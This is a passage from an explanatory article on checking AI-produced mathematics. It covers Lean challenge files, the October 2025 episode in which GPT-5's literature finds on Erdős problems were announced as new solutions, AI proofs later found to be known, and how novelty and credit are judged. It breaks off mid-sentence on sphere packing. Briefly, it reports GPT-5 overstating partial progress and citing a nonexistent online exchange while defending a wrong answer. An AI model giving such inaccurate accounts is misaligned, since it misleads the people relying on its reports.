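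New definitions need tests. Formal Conjectures includes 2,752 short checks or basic facts, more than a third of its statements, to show that definitions behave as expected. A test as simple as "*x* + 1 has only odd coefficients" would have failed for the faulty definition of polynomials with odd coefficients. Firsching and colleagues also require a review by people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics, although contributors now write most new statements with AI tools and reviewers increasingly use AI as well. Even a good statement can change meaning when a Mathlib update changes a definition it uses, so the project publishes frozen versions for anyone who needs a fixed target.

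It also helps to write the statement, as a challenge file for Comparator, before anyone has a proof. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, December 2025) calls for such files for many open problems, so that everyone has the same target. Rute adds that the target itself could be wrong, so the file moves the reader's trust from the person who wrote the proof to the person who wrote the statement. This is an improvement when they are different people, especially if the statement has been public for months and others have tried to find errors in it.

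In 2026 this arrangement worked for some major claims. After Alpöge announced a solution of the Hopf problem, which asks whether the six-dimensional sphere can carry a complex structure, a Lean proof of the statement already in Formal Conjectures confirmed it. The same happened with a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomial maps. OpenAI also used the collection's statement, changing only the notation and other technical details, for its proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid.

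The Navier–Stokes result also shows the limits of a good challenge file. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official problem statement offers four alternatives and asks for a proof of any one. OpenAI proved the two in which the fluid breaks down, both of which allow an outside force. This answers the institute's question, but whether a fluid can break down without an outside force is a different question and needs a different statement.

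Questions that ask for a value bring a further difficulty. Suppose a problem asks for the smallest number with a certain property. A solver could give "the smallest number with this property" as its answer and prove that this is correct. The kernel would rightly accept the proof, but nobody would have learned which number it is. Formal Conjectures keeps the answer in a separate definition so that people can inspect it, and Firsching and colleagues say that Lean cannot judge whether an answer is meaningful.

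Challenge files are hardest to arrange for ordinary research papers. In the discussion that Rute started, the mathematician Timothy Chow said that experts can agree in advance on the statement of a famous conjecture, but that a typical referee would find it very hard to confirm that the Lean version of a lemma or theorem in a preprint matches the text. Most results in a release of 722 manuscripts are closer to the preprint case. OpenAI did include challenge files for Comparator, and the one for paper 194 contains Corollary 5.4. Comparator can confirm that the code proves the statement in that file, but it cannot detect that the paper's title result is stronger.

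## The October 2025 claims about Erdős problems

An announcement can state a theorem correctly and still be wrong about the theorem's history. In October 2025, a senior OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of Paul Erdős. All ten already had published solutions, some of them decades old.

### Bloom's website and the label "open"

Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, often with a cash prize for the first answer. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, found it hard to keep track of which ones had been solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he began a list for his own use in early 2023 and put it on a website mainly so that he could reach it from anywhere. Each problem has a number, a status, and a page of known results with references.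 Visitors have also been able to comment since August 2025. Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, counts 1,221 problems on the site on October 17, 2026, 576 resolved and 645 unresolved.

Erdős Problems lists a problem as open when Bloom knows of no paper that solves it. By December 2025, every open problem on the site carried a disclaimer that the status "reflects the current belief of the owner of this website", along with advice to search the literature before putting much effort into the problem. An older copy of the site has only the word OPEN above the question, with no disclaimer.

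Solved problems end up on the open list because Erdős posed his questions across a huge number of papers, and the answers are just as scattered. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, worked on what is now problem 490 as a graduate student and recommended it to other students as a beautiful problem, but later found that a 1976 paper had solved it. The paper is hard to find by searching because its title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", doesn't identify which of thousands of problems it solves.

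People who know all the same papers can still disagree about whether a problem is solved. In *Open Erdös Problems Milestone* (Huschenbeth, 2026), a discussion among Lean users, Bloom gives the example of a statement proved for all large whole numbers, which leaves a finite but perhaps enormous calculation. Bloom writes that whether this counts as solved is "somewhat of a matter of taste".

### How "listed as open" became "unsolved"

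The episode began with problem 339. A set of whole numbers is an additive basis of order *r* if every large enough whole number is the sum of at most *r* of its members. The squares are a basis of order 4, since every positive whole number is a sum of at most four squares. If the sum must use exactly *r* different members, some numbers may be lost. For example, 15 is 9 + 4 + 1 + 1, but it is not a sum of four different squares. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether the share of whole numbers that are sums of this stricter kind must always stay above some fixed positive level.

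Sawhney thought the question looked too approachable to still be open. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math*, he pasted the problem into ChatGPT one evening, and the reply pointed to a reference. Hegyvári, Hennecart and Plagne had proved in 2003, in *A proof of two Erdos' conjectures on restricted addition and further results*, that the answer is yes.

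Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, described this find on X on October 11, 2025, by his later account, though eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) gives the date as October 12. He called GPT-5 Pro "superhuman at literature search" and joked that it had "solved" problem 339 by finding that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier.

Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then ran the same search on the rest of the list. Sellke posted that after thousands of queries to GPT-5, they had solutions to ten problems, numbers 223, 339, 494, 515, 621, 822, 883 (its second part), 903, 1043 and 1079. They had also found significant partial progress on eleven others, which they added to Bloom's site. An earlier post in the same thread had made it clearer that this was a literature search.

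On Friday, October 17, Bubeck posted about the ten problems, this time without the joke. Around the same weekend Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted the version that caused the trouble. Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down* preserves the wording, since Weil later deleted the post. Here are the key phrases side by side, with Bloom's reply:

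| Author | How the solutions came about | Status of the problems |
|---|---|---|
| Bubeck, first post | GPT-5 "solved" it, in Bubeck's own quotation marks | "solved 20 years ago" |
| Sellke | "we found solutions" | "listed as open" |
| Weil | "GPT-5 just found solutions" | "previously unsolved", "open for decades" |
| Bloom | "GPT-5 found references" | "I personally was unaware of" them |

Sellke and Weil both wrote "found solutions", which can mean either locating existing solutions or working out new ones. Sellke's "listed as open" is accurate and allows both readings, but a reader has to know how Bloom's catalogue works to see why a problem listed as open might already have a published solution. Weil's "previously unsolved" implies that GPT-5 worked out the solutions itself, because nobody can locate a solution that doesn't exist yet.

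The change from "we" to "GPT-5" had a similar effect, since it left out the two mathematicians who had set up the search and checked the results. The description of the partial results changed in a similar way. Sellke had written that GPT-5 "found significant partial progress", but Weil wrote that it "made progress".

Bloom answered on X that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation" and that "open" on the site meant only that he knew of no paper with a solution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the affair "embarrassing", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, mocked OpenAI for falling for its own hype. Weil deleted his post and said he had misunderstood Sellke's. Bubeck deleted his Friday post the next day and said people had misunderstood him.

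Weil is easier to believe than Bubeck. Weil's post is what one would expect from someone who read "listed as open" without knowing the catalogue, but Bubeck had explained the literature search himself six days before. The Decoder points out that Bubeck used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions" even though he knew what GPT-5 had contributed, and Gary Marcus rejects his explanation altogether in the post *Erdosgate*. In a longer statement, which Marcus quotes, Bubeck conceded that his posts had caused unnecessary confusion. He wrote that the point was "not about AIs discovering new results on their own" but about helping researchers find their way through existing knowledge.

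Some press coverage was then too harsh on the model. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that it had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own. Landymore, in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*, compared what it did to copying someone else's homework. But GPT-5 had returned references to other people's papers, which is how Sawhney and Sellke knew that the problems were solved, and a person made the false claim of discovery. *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (Nusca, 2025) is fairer and quotes Bloom's view that the model's literature searching was "already useful and impressive enough".

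### The November account

A month later, Sawhney and Sellke described the same work at length, in much more careful wording, in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). They write that on October 31, 2025, the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open, and that in practice the label means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. They claim to have *located* previously published solutions to ten problems. They now count ten partial results instead of eleven, because the entry for problem 1041 actually corrected a misprint in the question. Their one claim of a new solution, to problem 848, appears in a separate chapter, which credits three commenters on Bloom's site whose suggestions they combined with an idea from GPT-5.

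For every open problem, they gave GPT-5 a link to the problem's page or a screenshot of it and told it to search for a solution despite the "open" label. Automated tools ran many queries in parallel, and GPT-5 also filtered the answers. Bloom assigned the problem numbers himself, so older papers do not use them, and GPT-5 had to search by mathematical content.

One of the finds was a solution to Problem 1043. The problem takes a polynomial *f* with leading coefficient 1 and asks whether the region of the complex plane where |*f*(*z*)| ≤ 1 always casts a shadow of length at most 2 on some straight line. The answer is no. In 1961 Christian Pommerenke gave an example in which every shadow is longer than 2.386, but he did so in a passing remark between two theorems, and the paper's review in MathSciNet, the standard database, does not mention it. Most of the argument is in an earlier paper of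 his in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained so that Sawhney and Sellke could check the argument.

The existing solution to problem 515 was hard to recognize because it used different vocabulary. The problem concerns integrals of |*f*|^(−*λ*) along a path to infinity, where *f* is an entire function, meaning one that is complex-differentiable everywhere in the plane. A 1984 paper solves it without mentioning Erdős or the problem, by proving a theorem about subharmonic functions, a wider class that includes the logarithm of |*f*|. A reader also has to check that the paper's definition of subharmonic allows the value minus infinity, which the logarithm takes wherever *f* is zero. GPT-5 pointed out the passages that settle this.

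The partial result on Problem 750 needed a step of reasoning. The problem asks for a graph with infinite chromatic number in which every set of *m* vertices contains nearly *m*/2 vertices that are not joined to one another. A 1982 paper constructs graphs in which every such set contains at least (1 − *ε*)*m* vertices that split into two sides, with no joined pair inside either side. GPT-5 found the paper and used the larger side, which has at least (1 − *ε*)*m*/2 vertices, more than the (1/2 − *ε*)*m* required.

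This is good evidence that a language model can find mathematics that an ordinary keyword search would miss. Most of the evidence comes from people who worked for OpenAI, but that matters less than usual, because anyone can open the papers they list. Sawhney and Sellke report that the references were generally accurate and that they saw no invented ones, although GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial progress. They don't say how many false leads they had to discard. Elsewhere in the same paper, two computer scientists report that GPT-5 cited a nonexistent exchange on a question-and-answer website while defending a wrong answer, so a person still has to open each reference.

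Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA who was then a frequent commenter on Bloom's site, had described this kind of work as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. After the October search, Tao, Bloom and others began posting failed AI searches on the problem pages as well. Sawhney and Sellke call these a "soft certificate" that the literature probably holds no solution. Such searches can still miss solutions. Quanta Magazine reports that in January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind went through 700 problems still labelled open and found forgotten solutions to nine more. A few of these nine problems may have been new to the site, but the October search had probably missed most of them.

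Ten wrong labels in roughly 700 is an error rate of about 1.4%, and the nine later finds bring it to nearly 3%. The label is therefore quite reliable, and if Weil had picked ten problems at random from the open list, all ten would probably have been unsolved. But Sawhney and Sellke had asked GPT-5 to look for problems with a published solution, so every problem it correctly identified was one whose label was wrong.

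### What a proof checker would have changed

No proof checker was used in this episode, and there was little for one to check. GPT-5 had supplied references rather than proofs for the ten problems, and references can be verified only by reading them.

If the team had formalized all ten published solutions in Lean, with faithful statements and no `sorry`, the kernel would have accepted them. Pommerenke's example, for instance, is as valid now as it was in 1961. Weil's post would still have been false, even with a link to the ten machine-checked proofs, because "previously unsolved" is a claim about what mathematicians had proved before October 2025, and the Lean code would not depend on that.

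The code might well have made the false claim more convincing. A sceptical reader could have compiled it, listed the axioms, run a second kernel and found nothing wrong. These checks would only have confirmed that the ten answers were correct, which nobody disputed. Bloom objected that other people had found them first.

Formalizing the solutions would still have been worthwhile, because published proofs contain mistakes. Sellke's October post noted, for example, that Erdős's paper on problem 827 had an error, which Martínez and Roldán-Pensado later explained and repaired. The kernel would have rejected the faulty step. If GPT-5 had written the Lean code and nobody had formalized the solutions before, OpenAI could truthfully have announced the first machine-checked proofs of ten solved problems. The database behind Bloom's site records a problem's status separately from whether it has a solution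 in Lean. By Willems's count, 318 problems had a Lean solution in October 2026.

The evidence that refuted Weil's post was much easier to obtain than a formal proof, because it was in the references GPT-5 had returned, each with an author and a date. Anyone who looked up the paper for problem 339 would have seen that it was dated 2003. When an AI system writes its own proof, as happened with other Erdős problems within months, it may give no reference to look up, and somebody has to find out separately whether the result was already known.

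## Whether a result is new

When an AI system writes its own proof, the claim that the result is new can mean several things. The theorem may be one that nobody had proved before, or the proof may reach a known theorem by an argument that nobody had used. Mathematicians value both, and they publish new proofs of known theorems because a second argument may be shorter or work in more cases. But a result can also seem new only because neither the solver nor the people who checked the solution knew that somebody had already proved it.

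The headline "AI solves open problem" could describe any of these cases, and the Lean kernel could accept a proof in any of them. Telling them apart requires a search of earlier mathematics. Finding one earlier paper with the result is enough to refute a claim of novelty, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the result is new, because the earlier proof may be in a thesis, a letter or a journal that no database covers, or it may use different vocabulary.

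One valid proof settles a conjecture for good, however many attempts failed before it, but a claim that the result is new remains provisional because people may still find an earlier proof.

### Correct proofs that came too late

Around the start of 2026, AI systems wrote correct proofs for a series of problems that Bloom's site listed as open, but several of them turned out to have been solved already.

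Problem 333 concerns any set *A* of whole numbers with density zero, meaning that its share of the first *N* numbers shrinks to zero as *N* grows. It asks whether there is always a set *B*, with far fewer than √*N* members up to *N*, such that every member of *A* is a sum of two members of *B*. The answer is no, essentially because there are too few such sets *B* to cover every possible *A*. GPT-5.2 Pro's solution drew attention on social media as the first time an AI had solved an Erdős problem entirely by itself. Feng, Trinh and colleagues explain in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026) that the answer follows immediately from a theorem that Erdős and Donald Newman published in 1977, before Erdős posed the question.

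Problem 397 concerns the central binomial coefficients C(2*m*, *m*), which count the ways to choose *m* things from 2*m*. Erdős and Graham asked whether only finitely many products of different central binomial coefficients equal another such product with no factor in common. Write *c*(*m*) for C(2*m*, *m*). Then for every *k* from 3 upward,

*c*(*k*) · *c*(2*k* − 2) · *c*(8*k*² − 8*k* + 2) = *c*(*k* − 1) · *c*(2*k*) · *c*(8*k*² − 8*k* + 1).

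The identity holds because *c*(*x*) is 2(2*x* − 1)/*x* times *c*(*x* − 1). For *k* = 3, it gives 20 × 70 × *c*(50) = 6 × 924 × *c*(49), which is correct because *c*(50) is 3.96 times *c*(49). So there are infinitely many solutions. A Google DeepMind system found this family first, and GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle later found it too, with a Lean proof. The problem then turned out to be nearly identical to a 2012 question, which *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) identifies as Problem 3 on the first day of the Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone on a forum discussing the test had complained that the question was too easy.

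Problem 481 also has a short solution. The problem starts with a list containing only the number 1 and a few rules of the form "multiply by *a* and add *b*", where every *a* and *b* is a positive whole number. Each new list comes from applying every rule to every number on the previous list. The problem is to show that if the reciprocals of the multipliers add up to more than 1, some list must contain the same number twice.

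The proof is a counting argument. After *k* steps, a number is at most (1 + *Bk*) times the product of the multipliers used, where *B* is the largest number that any rule adds. If we group the possible sequences of *k* rules by how often each rule occurs, all sequences in a group have the same product *P*. Dividing the number of sequences in each group by its *P* and adding the results gives *Sᵏ*. With *r* rules there are at most (*k* + 1)*ʳ* groups, and *Sᵏ* eventually outgrows any polynomial in *k*. For large *k*, some group therefore contains more than (1 + *Bk*)*P* sequences. These all produce whole numbers no larger than (1 + *Bk*)*P*, so two of them must produce the same number. David Klarner had published a solution in 1982.

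Problem 897, on additive functions, and problem 1026 followed the same pattern. For 1026, Aristotle proved in Lean that any sequence of *k*² distinct positive numbers has an increasing or decreasing subsequence that sums to at least 1/*k* of the total. This is a weighted form of a theorem that Erdős and George Szekeres published in 1935, and it was already in the literature too.

### When an old theorem already implies the new one

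Problem 281 is harder to classify. It concerns an infinite list of whole numbers *n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃ and so on. For each *nᵢ*, one chooses a remainder and removes every whole number that leaves that remainder when divided by *nᵢ*. Suppose the numbers left over have density zero whichever remainders one chooses. Erdős and Graham asked whether, for any positive density, however small, some finite part of the list must leave less than that density whatever the remainders.

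The answer is yes, and it follows from two older theorems. A theorem of C. A. Rogers shows that, for any finite list, choosing remainder 0 every time leaves the most numbers over, so it is enough to consider that choice, where the struck-out numbers are the multiples of the *nᵢ*. A theorem that Harold Davenport and Erdős proved in the 1930s implies that if the multiples of the whole list have density 1, then the density of the multiples of its first *k* members approaches 1 as *k* grows.

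An AI system had found another proof, which Feng and colleagues note is distinct from the one in the literature. Their text counts Problem 281 among the redundant results, but a table in the same paper lists it among novel AI solutions. Both classifications are defensible because the theorem could already be derived from known results while the proof was new, but a reader who sees only one of them will be misled.

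The case also raises the question of how close an old theorem must be to a new one for the new one to count as known, which no search can answer. Roughly, mathematicians count a result as known if a specialist could derive it from the old theorem in a few lines. If they counted every consequence of known results, nothing would be new, because every theorem follows from the axioms, and if they counted only word-for-word matches, almost everything would be new.

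Applying that standard evenly gives uncomfortable results. Problem 652 concerns the number of different distances between points in the plane. Feng and colleagues count their system's solution as the first correct one, but also say that it reduces immediately to published results. By the reasoning that made 281 redundant, 652 is at best borderline.

### Problem 728, with no earlier solution found

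The best-known AI solution with no known earlier proof is to problem 728. The problem comes from a paper by Erdős, Graham, Imre Ruzsa and Ernst Straus on the prime factors of binomial coefficients. The question is how large *a* + *b* − *n* can be when *a*! *b*! divides *n*! (*a* + *b* − *n*)!. As originally written, it had trivial answers. If *a* = *n*, for example, both products equal *n*! *b*!, so the condition holds for every *b*.

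Commenters on Bloom's site repaired the statement by working out what Erdős must have meant. One way to exclude the trivial cases is to require that *a* and *b* are both at most (1 − *ε*)*n* for some fixed positive *ε*. Kevin Barreto, a mathematician at Cambridge, then ran GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle on the problem, which produced a Lean proof. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026), the theorem states that for any constants 0 < *C*₁ < *C*₂ and any *ε* between 0 and 1/2, infinitely many triples with *a* and *b* between *εn* and (1 − *ε*)*n* satisfy the divisibility condition and have *a* + *b* − *n* between *C*₁ log *n* and *C*₂ log *n*.

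The proof sets *n* = 2*m*, *b* = *m* and *a* = *m* + *k*, which turns the condition into the claim that C(*m* + *k*, *k*) divides C(2*m*, *m*). Ernst Kummer proved in the 19th century that the number of times a prime *p* divides C(2*m*, *m*) equals the number of carries when one adds *m* to itself in base *p*. For *m* = 3, the coefficient is 20 = 2 × 2 × 5, and adding 3 to itself gives two carries in base 2 and one in base 5. So the proof requires an *m* that produces many carries in every small base at once. A digit of at least *p*/2 causes a carry, and roughly half of all digits are that large. The proof counts the numbers between *M* and 2*M* that have too few large digits, or that lie just before a multiple of an unusually high prime power. For large *M*, there are too few of these exceptions to fill the range, so a suitable *m* exists.

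KoishiChan, a pseudonymous commenter on the site, then led a search for earlier versions of the result, and Tao found further papers. Carl Pomerance had shown that for each fixed *k* ≥ 1, *n* + *k* divides C(2*n*, *n*) for almost all *n*. Like the AI's proof, his argument uses Kummer's theorem and the idea that digits behave as if they were random. Sothanaphan notes that the AI's proof differs by letting *k* grow like log *n* and by handling the divisor C(*m* + *k*, *k*) instead of the single factor *n* + *k*. Tao wrote in a post that, to the best of his knowledge, the AI's result did not appear in the existing literature, although similar results proved by similar methods did.

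This search is harder to interpret because the problem's statement had to be repaired. The exact problem is a recent reconstruction, so the absence of an identical theorem in older work is less surprising than it would be for a conjecture that mathematicians had stated correctly in 1975. The failure to find a stronger theorem that implies the result is more informative. Pomerance's response is also informative, because he was among the people most likely to know of an earlier proof, and he then wrote a note extending his own earlier work to reach similar results.

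The result is most reasonably classified as a new theorem proved by known methods. Barreto himself stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human ones, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes problem 728 as open but minor. Small changes to the proof also solved problems 729 and 401.

### Counts from large-scale attempts

Individual cases may be unrepresentative, because people talk most about spectacular successes and embarrassing mistakes. The study by Feng and colleagues is more systematic. From December 2 to 9, 2025, they ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia includes a checker that works in ordinary mathematical language, and it left 212 answers as potentially correct. Human mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these:

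- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
- 50 were technically correct but answered a question that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one.
- 13 were correct and answered the right question.

The 13 divide as follows in the version of February 5, 2026:

| Outcome | Problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| First known solution | 652, 1051 | 2 |
| First known solution to part of a problem | 654, 1040 | 2 |
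| Aletheia's own solution, with an earlier one found afterwards | 397, 659, 935, 1089 | 4 |
| Aletheia found that the literature already had a solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 | 5 |

So four results were apparently new and nine were already known. Some accounts, including *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, give five and eight because they count problem 935 as new. After the paper came out, the mathematician Wouter van Doorn pointed out that the question solved was almost identical to one in problem 367. He had posted the same construction as a comment on that problem's page on November 20, 2025, less than two weeks before Aletheia's run. Feng and colleagues found that Aletheia had not opened the page, and the comment was too recent to be in its training data. They moved 935 to the rediscoveries.

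At one point, the team counted nine apparently new results. That number fell as they investigated, again when they showed the solutions privately to outside experts, and again after publication. Each time, it fell because of earlier work found in the literature, never because of a mathematical error. The team describe this checking as the longest and hardest step of the project, and they call their final classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty".

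About 97% of the "open" labels on Bloom's site seem to be right, but the label is much less reliable for problems that an AI has just solved. This is a selection effect, because an AI system tends to solve the easy problems on the list, and those are more likely to have been solved before. Of the eight problems for which Aletheia produced its own solution, four had already been solved.

One of the four new results shows how easy such a problem can be. Problem 654 asks whether, among *n* points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must have nearly *n* different distances to the others. Aletheia's counterexample puts half the points on one axis, at plus and minus certain powers of 3, and half on the other, at plus and minus certain powers of 2. A circle meets each axis at most twice, so any four of these points on a circle would include two from each axis. By a theorem of school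 geometry, the product of two powers of 3 would then equal the product of two powers of 2, which is impossible here. Every point is equally far from the two points in each plus-and-minus pair on the other axis, so it has fewer than 3*n*/4 different distances to the other points. Feng and colleagues consider it plausible that people found all of their new solutions years ago but didn't think them important enough to publish.

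Tao's public wiki of AI contributions to the Erdős problems covers far more cases. Its data stop at June 30, 2026, and the page is no longer updated. *From Solvers to Research* gives these counts, among others:

| Category in the wiki | Problems |
|---|---|
| AI alone, no comparable earlier result identified | 57 |
| AI alone, comparable earlier result identified afterwards | 24 |
| AI alone, building on earlier results known beforehand | 37 |
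| People and AI together | 116 |
| AI literature search | 77 |
| Formalization | 184 |

"Alone" means that the wiki labels the human involvement as not significant. The first two rows cover 81 problems on which AI worked without a known comparable result. A comparable result later emerged for 24 of them, or about 30%, a rough figure that is probably too low. The categories overlap, and they mix full solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones. Editors also move entries when somebody finds earlier work, and people don't search equally hard for every entry. *From Solvers to Research* also warns that the counts are not success rates, because the wiki does not record how many problems people tried and failed to solve with AI. Scientific American, citing an earlier version of the wiki, credited AI tools with helping to move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October 2025,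 mostly by literature search.

The same pattern appears beyond Erdős's problems. Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026), in *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, had AI agents look for open questions in 1,433 papers on functional analysis, the area that includes the study of Banach spaces. The agents recorded 126 full solutions and 102 counterexamples. They also recorded 140 questions that another paper had explicitly answered, and 116 that an existing theorem answered after the agent reformulated them. By the agents' count, slightly more than half of these 484 questions had already been settled. Most of these records are the agents' own claims, which no person has checked. People reviewed 41 result packets, verifying 31 and rejecting 10.

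### What a failed search is worth

A search that could have found an earlier solution but did not is some evidence that a result is new, and a simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how much. Acuaviva and Acuaviva caution that their agents' failure to find an earlier result is not evidence of novelty, which is too strict if taken literally.

Take the earlier count of 13 solved problems, with 5 new and 8 already known. Before any search, a randomly chosen solution has a 5 in 13 chance of being new, or 38%. Suppose that a search finds 70% of the earlier solutions that exist. The search will come up empty for all 5 new results and for about 30% of the 8 known ones, which is 2.4. The chance that a result is new after a failed search is therefore

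5 / (5 + 0.3 × 8) = 5 / 7.4 ≈ 68%.

With the later count of 4 new and 9 known, the same search raises the chance that a result is new from 31% to 60%. In both cases, a result that passes a fairly good search is more likely new than not, but about a third or more of such results are already known. With the first set of numbers, the search would have to find about 97% of earlier solutions to raise the chance to 95%.

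The 70% figure is only an illustration, and the true figure depends on the problem. In the Google DeepMind study, only four of the nine results that once looked new still do, which suggests that early searches do worse than one would hope.

If a second search also finds 70% of earlier solutions, and its misses are independent of the first's, then both searches miss only 9%, and the chance of novelty rises to about 87%. But two searches that use the same databases will tend to miss the same obscure papers, so the second helps less than this. Combining different kinds of search works better, for example an AI search of the literature, a query to a specialist and a public post that invites corrections. That mixture brought the Google DeepMind count down, and 728 has been through most of it.

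### Automating the search

AI literature search is already the strongest single tool for checking whether a result is new. It found the ten forgotten solutions in October 2025, and Aletheia found the 1977 theorem that settles problem 333 before anyone announced the problem as solved. But the October search missed that solution, even though Erdős co-wrote the paper containing it.

The solution to problem 1089 was in a passing remark in a 1981 paper by Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai, who seem not to have known that they were answering Erdős. Aletheia mentions the sequel to that paper many times in its reasoning but never the paper itself, and human experts eventually found the remark. Most of an answer to problem 659 was in a 2014 blog post. The earlier source for 397 was a contest paper, and the one for 935 was a comment on another page of the same website. A search engine that covers only journals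 would have missed the last three sources.

One proposal would build the search into a Lean-based system. Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, describes AViD Journal, a program that takes a mathematics paper, has a language model translate its theorems into Lean, and issues a verdict on the novelty of each. It uses three tests:

1. Can one of Lean's standard automatic tactics prove the statement within a time limit of 10 to 30 seconds? If so, the program calls the theorem trivial.
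2. Does the statement already exist? The program looks in Mathlib first, and then in two indexes with about 17 million statements from papers and books. A language model compares the candidates with the original.
3. If Mathlib has the theorem, is the new proof different? The program compares the sets of earlier results that the two proofs use.

The eight possible verdicts include a new statement, a new proof, a result known in the literature, and a grey zone that needs human review.

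The third test is meant to detect a new proof of a known theorem. It divides the number of results that both proofs use by the number that at least one of them uses, then subtracts the quotient from 1 to get a distance. The program treats two proofs as different if their distance is above 0.5. Two different proofs that √2 is irrational shared 5 of 18 results, so their distance was 0.72. The test failed on Euclid's and Euler's proofs that there are infinitely many primes, which any mathematician would call different. Both Lean versions called the same Mathlib theorem. The test compares formalizations, which may not preserve the original idea of a proof.

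Porto tested the whole system on five papers that their authors had withdrawn because the results were already known, and on five ordinary papers. The program translated seven of the ten. The four translations of withdrawn papers were faithful, but the program detected none of the duplicates. The three translations of ordinary papers were unfaithful, so they can't be used to estimate how often the program raises false alarms. The sample is tiny, but Porto also found why the program missed the duplicates, and that finding is more general.

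Twelve withdrawal notices named the earlier work that the paper had duplicated. Porto searched both indexes by name for the twelve earlier works and found none of them. Many were classical results from before online preprints, including a theorem that Hardy and Littlewood proved around 1928. Improving the comparison step can't help if the index doesn't contain the earlier work.

The program also wrongly flagged some papers as duplicates until Porto corrected these mistakes. It flagged a 2012 paper as a duplicate of one from 2018, and it matched three papers with their own entries in the index.

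Porto expects the method to do better when several groups announce similar results within days, as happened after the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026. In such cases the possible duplicates are recent and public, so the gaps in old literature matter much less. But the program dates preprints by their identifiers, which give only the month, so it cannot yet determine which of two papers from the same week came first.

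### Adding a library to the checker

The kernel receives no record of earlier mathematics. An obvious reply is to give the checker a dated library of everything people have proved and have it reject any theorem the library already contains, so that novelty would be as checkable as validity.

Such a checker would certify that the theorem is absent from that particular library. Adding to the library could reverse that verdict, even though the proof had not changed. The solution to problem 397 might well pass as new if the library were Mathlib, but it would fail if the library included the Chinese contest problems.

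A bigger library would reduce this difficulty but not remove it. Even a complete formal library of published mathematics would leave out results proved only in unpublished work, such as a letter from 1970, and those results are not new. People or AI systems would also have to translate old papers into Lean, and a mistranslation would put the wrong theorem in the library.

Deciding whether a theorem is already in the library is difficult because, as with problem 281, the same theorem can take many forms. A program can look for an exact match, or it can try for a limited time to derive the new theorem from one in the library. Porto's program gives one such attempt 15 seconds. With unlimited time, a perfect prover could derive every provable theorem from the axioms alone, so nothing would count as new. Some limit is therefore necessary, and the people who set it are choosing what counts as new.

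Lean could still help to show that a result is old. If a critic thinks that an older theorem *Q* already covers the new theorem *P*, the critic can write a Lean proof that *Q* implies *P*, and the kernel will check it. For problem 281, this would be the short derivation from the theorems of Rogers and of Davenport and Erdős. However, the check is not enough by itself, because once someone has proved *P*, it follows from any statement, including 2 + 2 = 4, by a proof that ignores the premise. A reader also has to see that the derivation is short and uses *Q*, and needs evidence from outside Lean that somebody proved *Q* earlier.

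Dated records can make it easier to check whether later results are new. Palomar, a public registry described in *From Solvers to Research*, stores fixed copies of Lean projects, each with a readable formal statement, and uses Comparator to check that the proof matches it. Palomar leaves judgments of novelty to experts. If many authors register their results, a later duplicate of a registered theorem should be fairly easy to find. Recognizing a duplicate of Klarner's 1982 result would still require somebody to know the paper or come across it.

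## Whether the credit is right

A theorem can be new even when the main idea of its proof came from somebody else. For example, a mathematician might adapt a colleague's published method to an unsolved problem. A literature search would correctly find no earlier proof, but the paper would still be misleading if it presented the method as the author's own.

It involves three duties:

- citing the earlier results that a proof uses or overlaps with
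- crediting the ideas and methods behind it, even if the author worked out every step afresh
- saying truthfully what people and machines each did

An author can fulfil one of these and neglect the others. For instance, a company might describe its AI system's role honestly but fail to credit the mathematicians whose ideas the system used. Several people accused OpenAI of this kind of lapse in August 2026.

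### OpenAI's "Ten advances"

At the start of that month, OpenAI released ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, found by a then-unreleased version of its Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model produced the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. The objections that followed were about credit rather than correctness.

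One of the ten results concerns sphere packing, the problem of finding the largest fraction of space that equal balls can fill without overlapping. In very high dimensions, mathematicians know only upper and lower bounds on the answer. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies showed how to get an upper bound from any suitable function *f*. For balls of radius 1, *f* must never be positive at distances of 2 or more from the origin, and its Fourier transform *f̂*, which describes *f* as a combination of waves, must never be negative and must be positive at 0.

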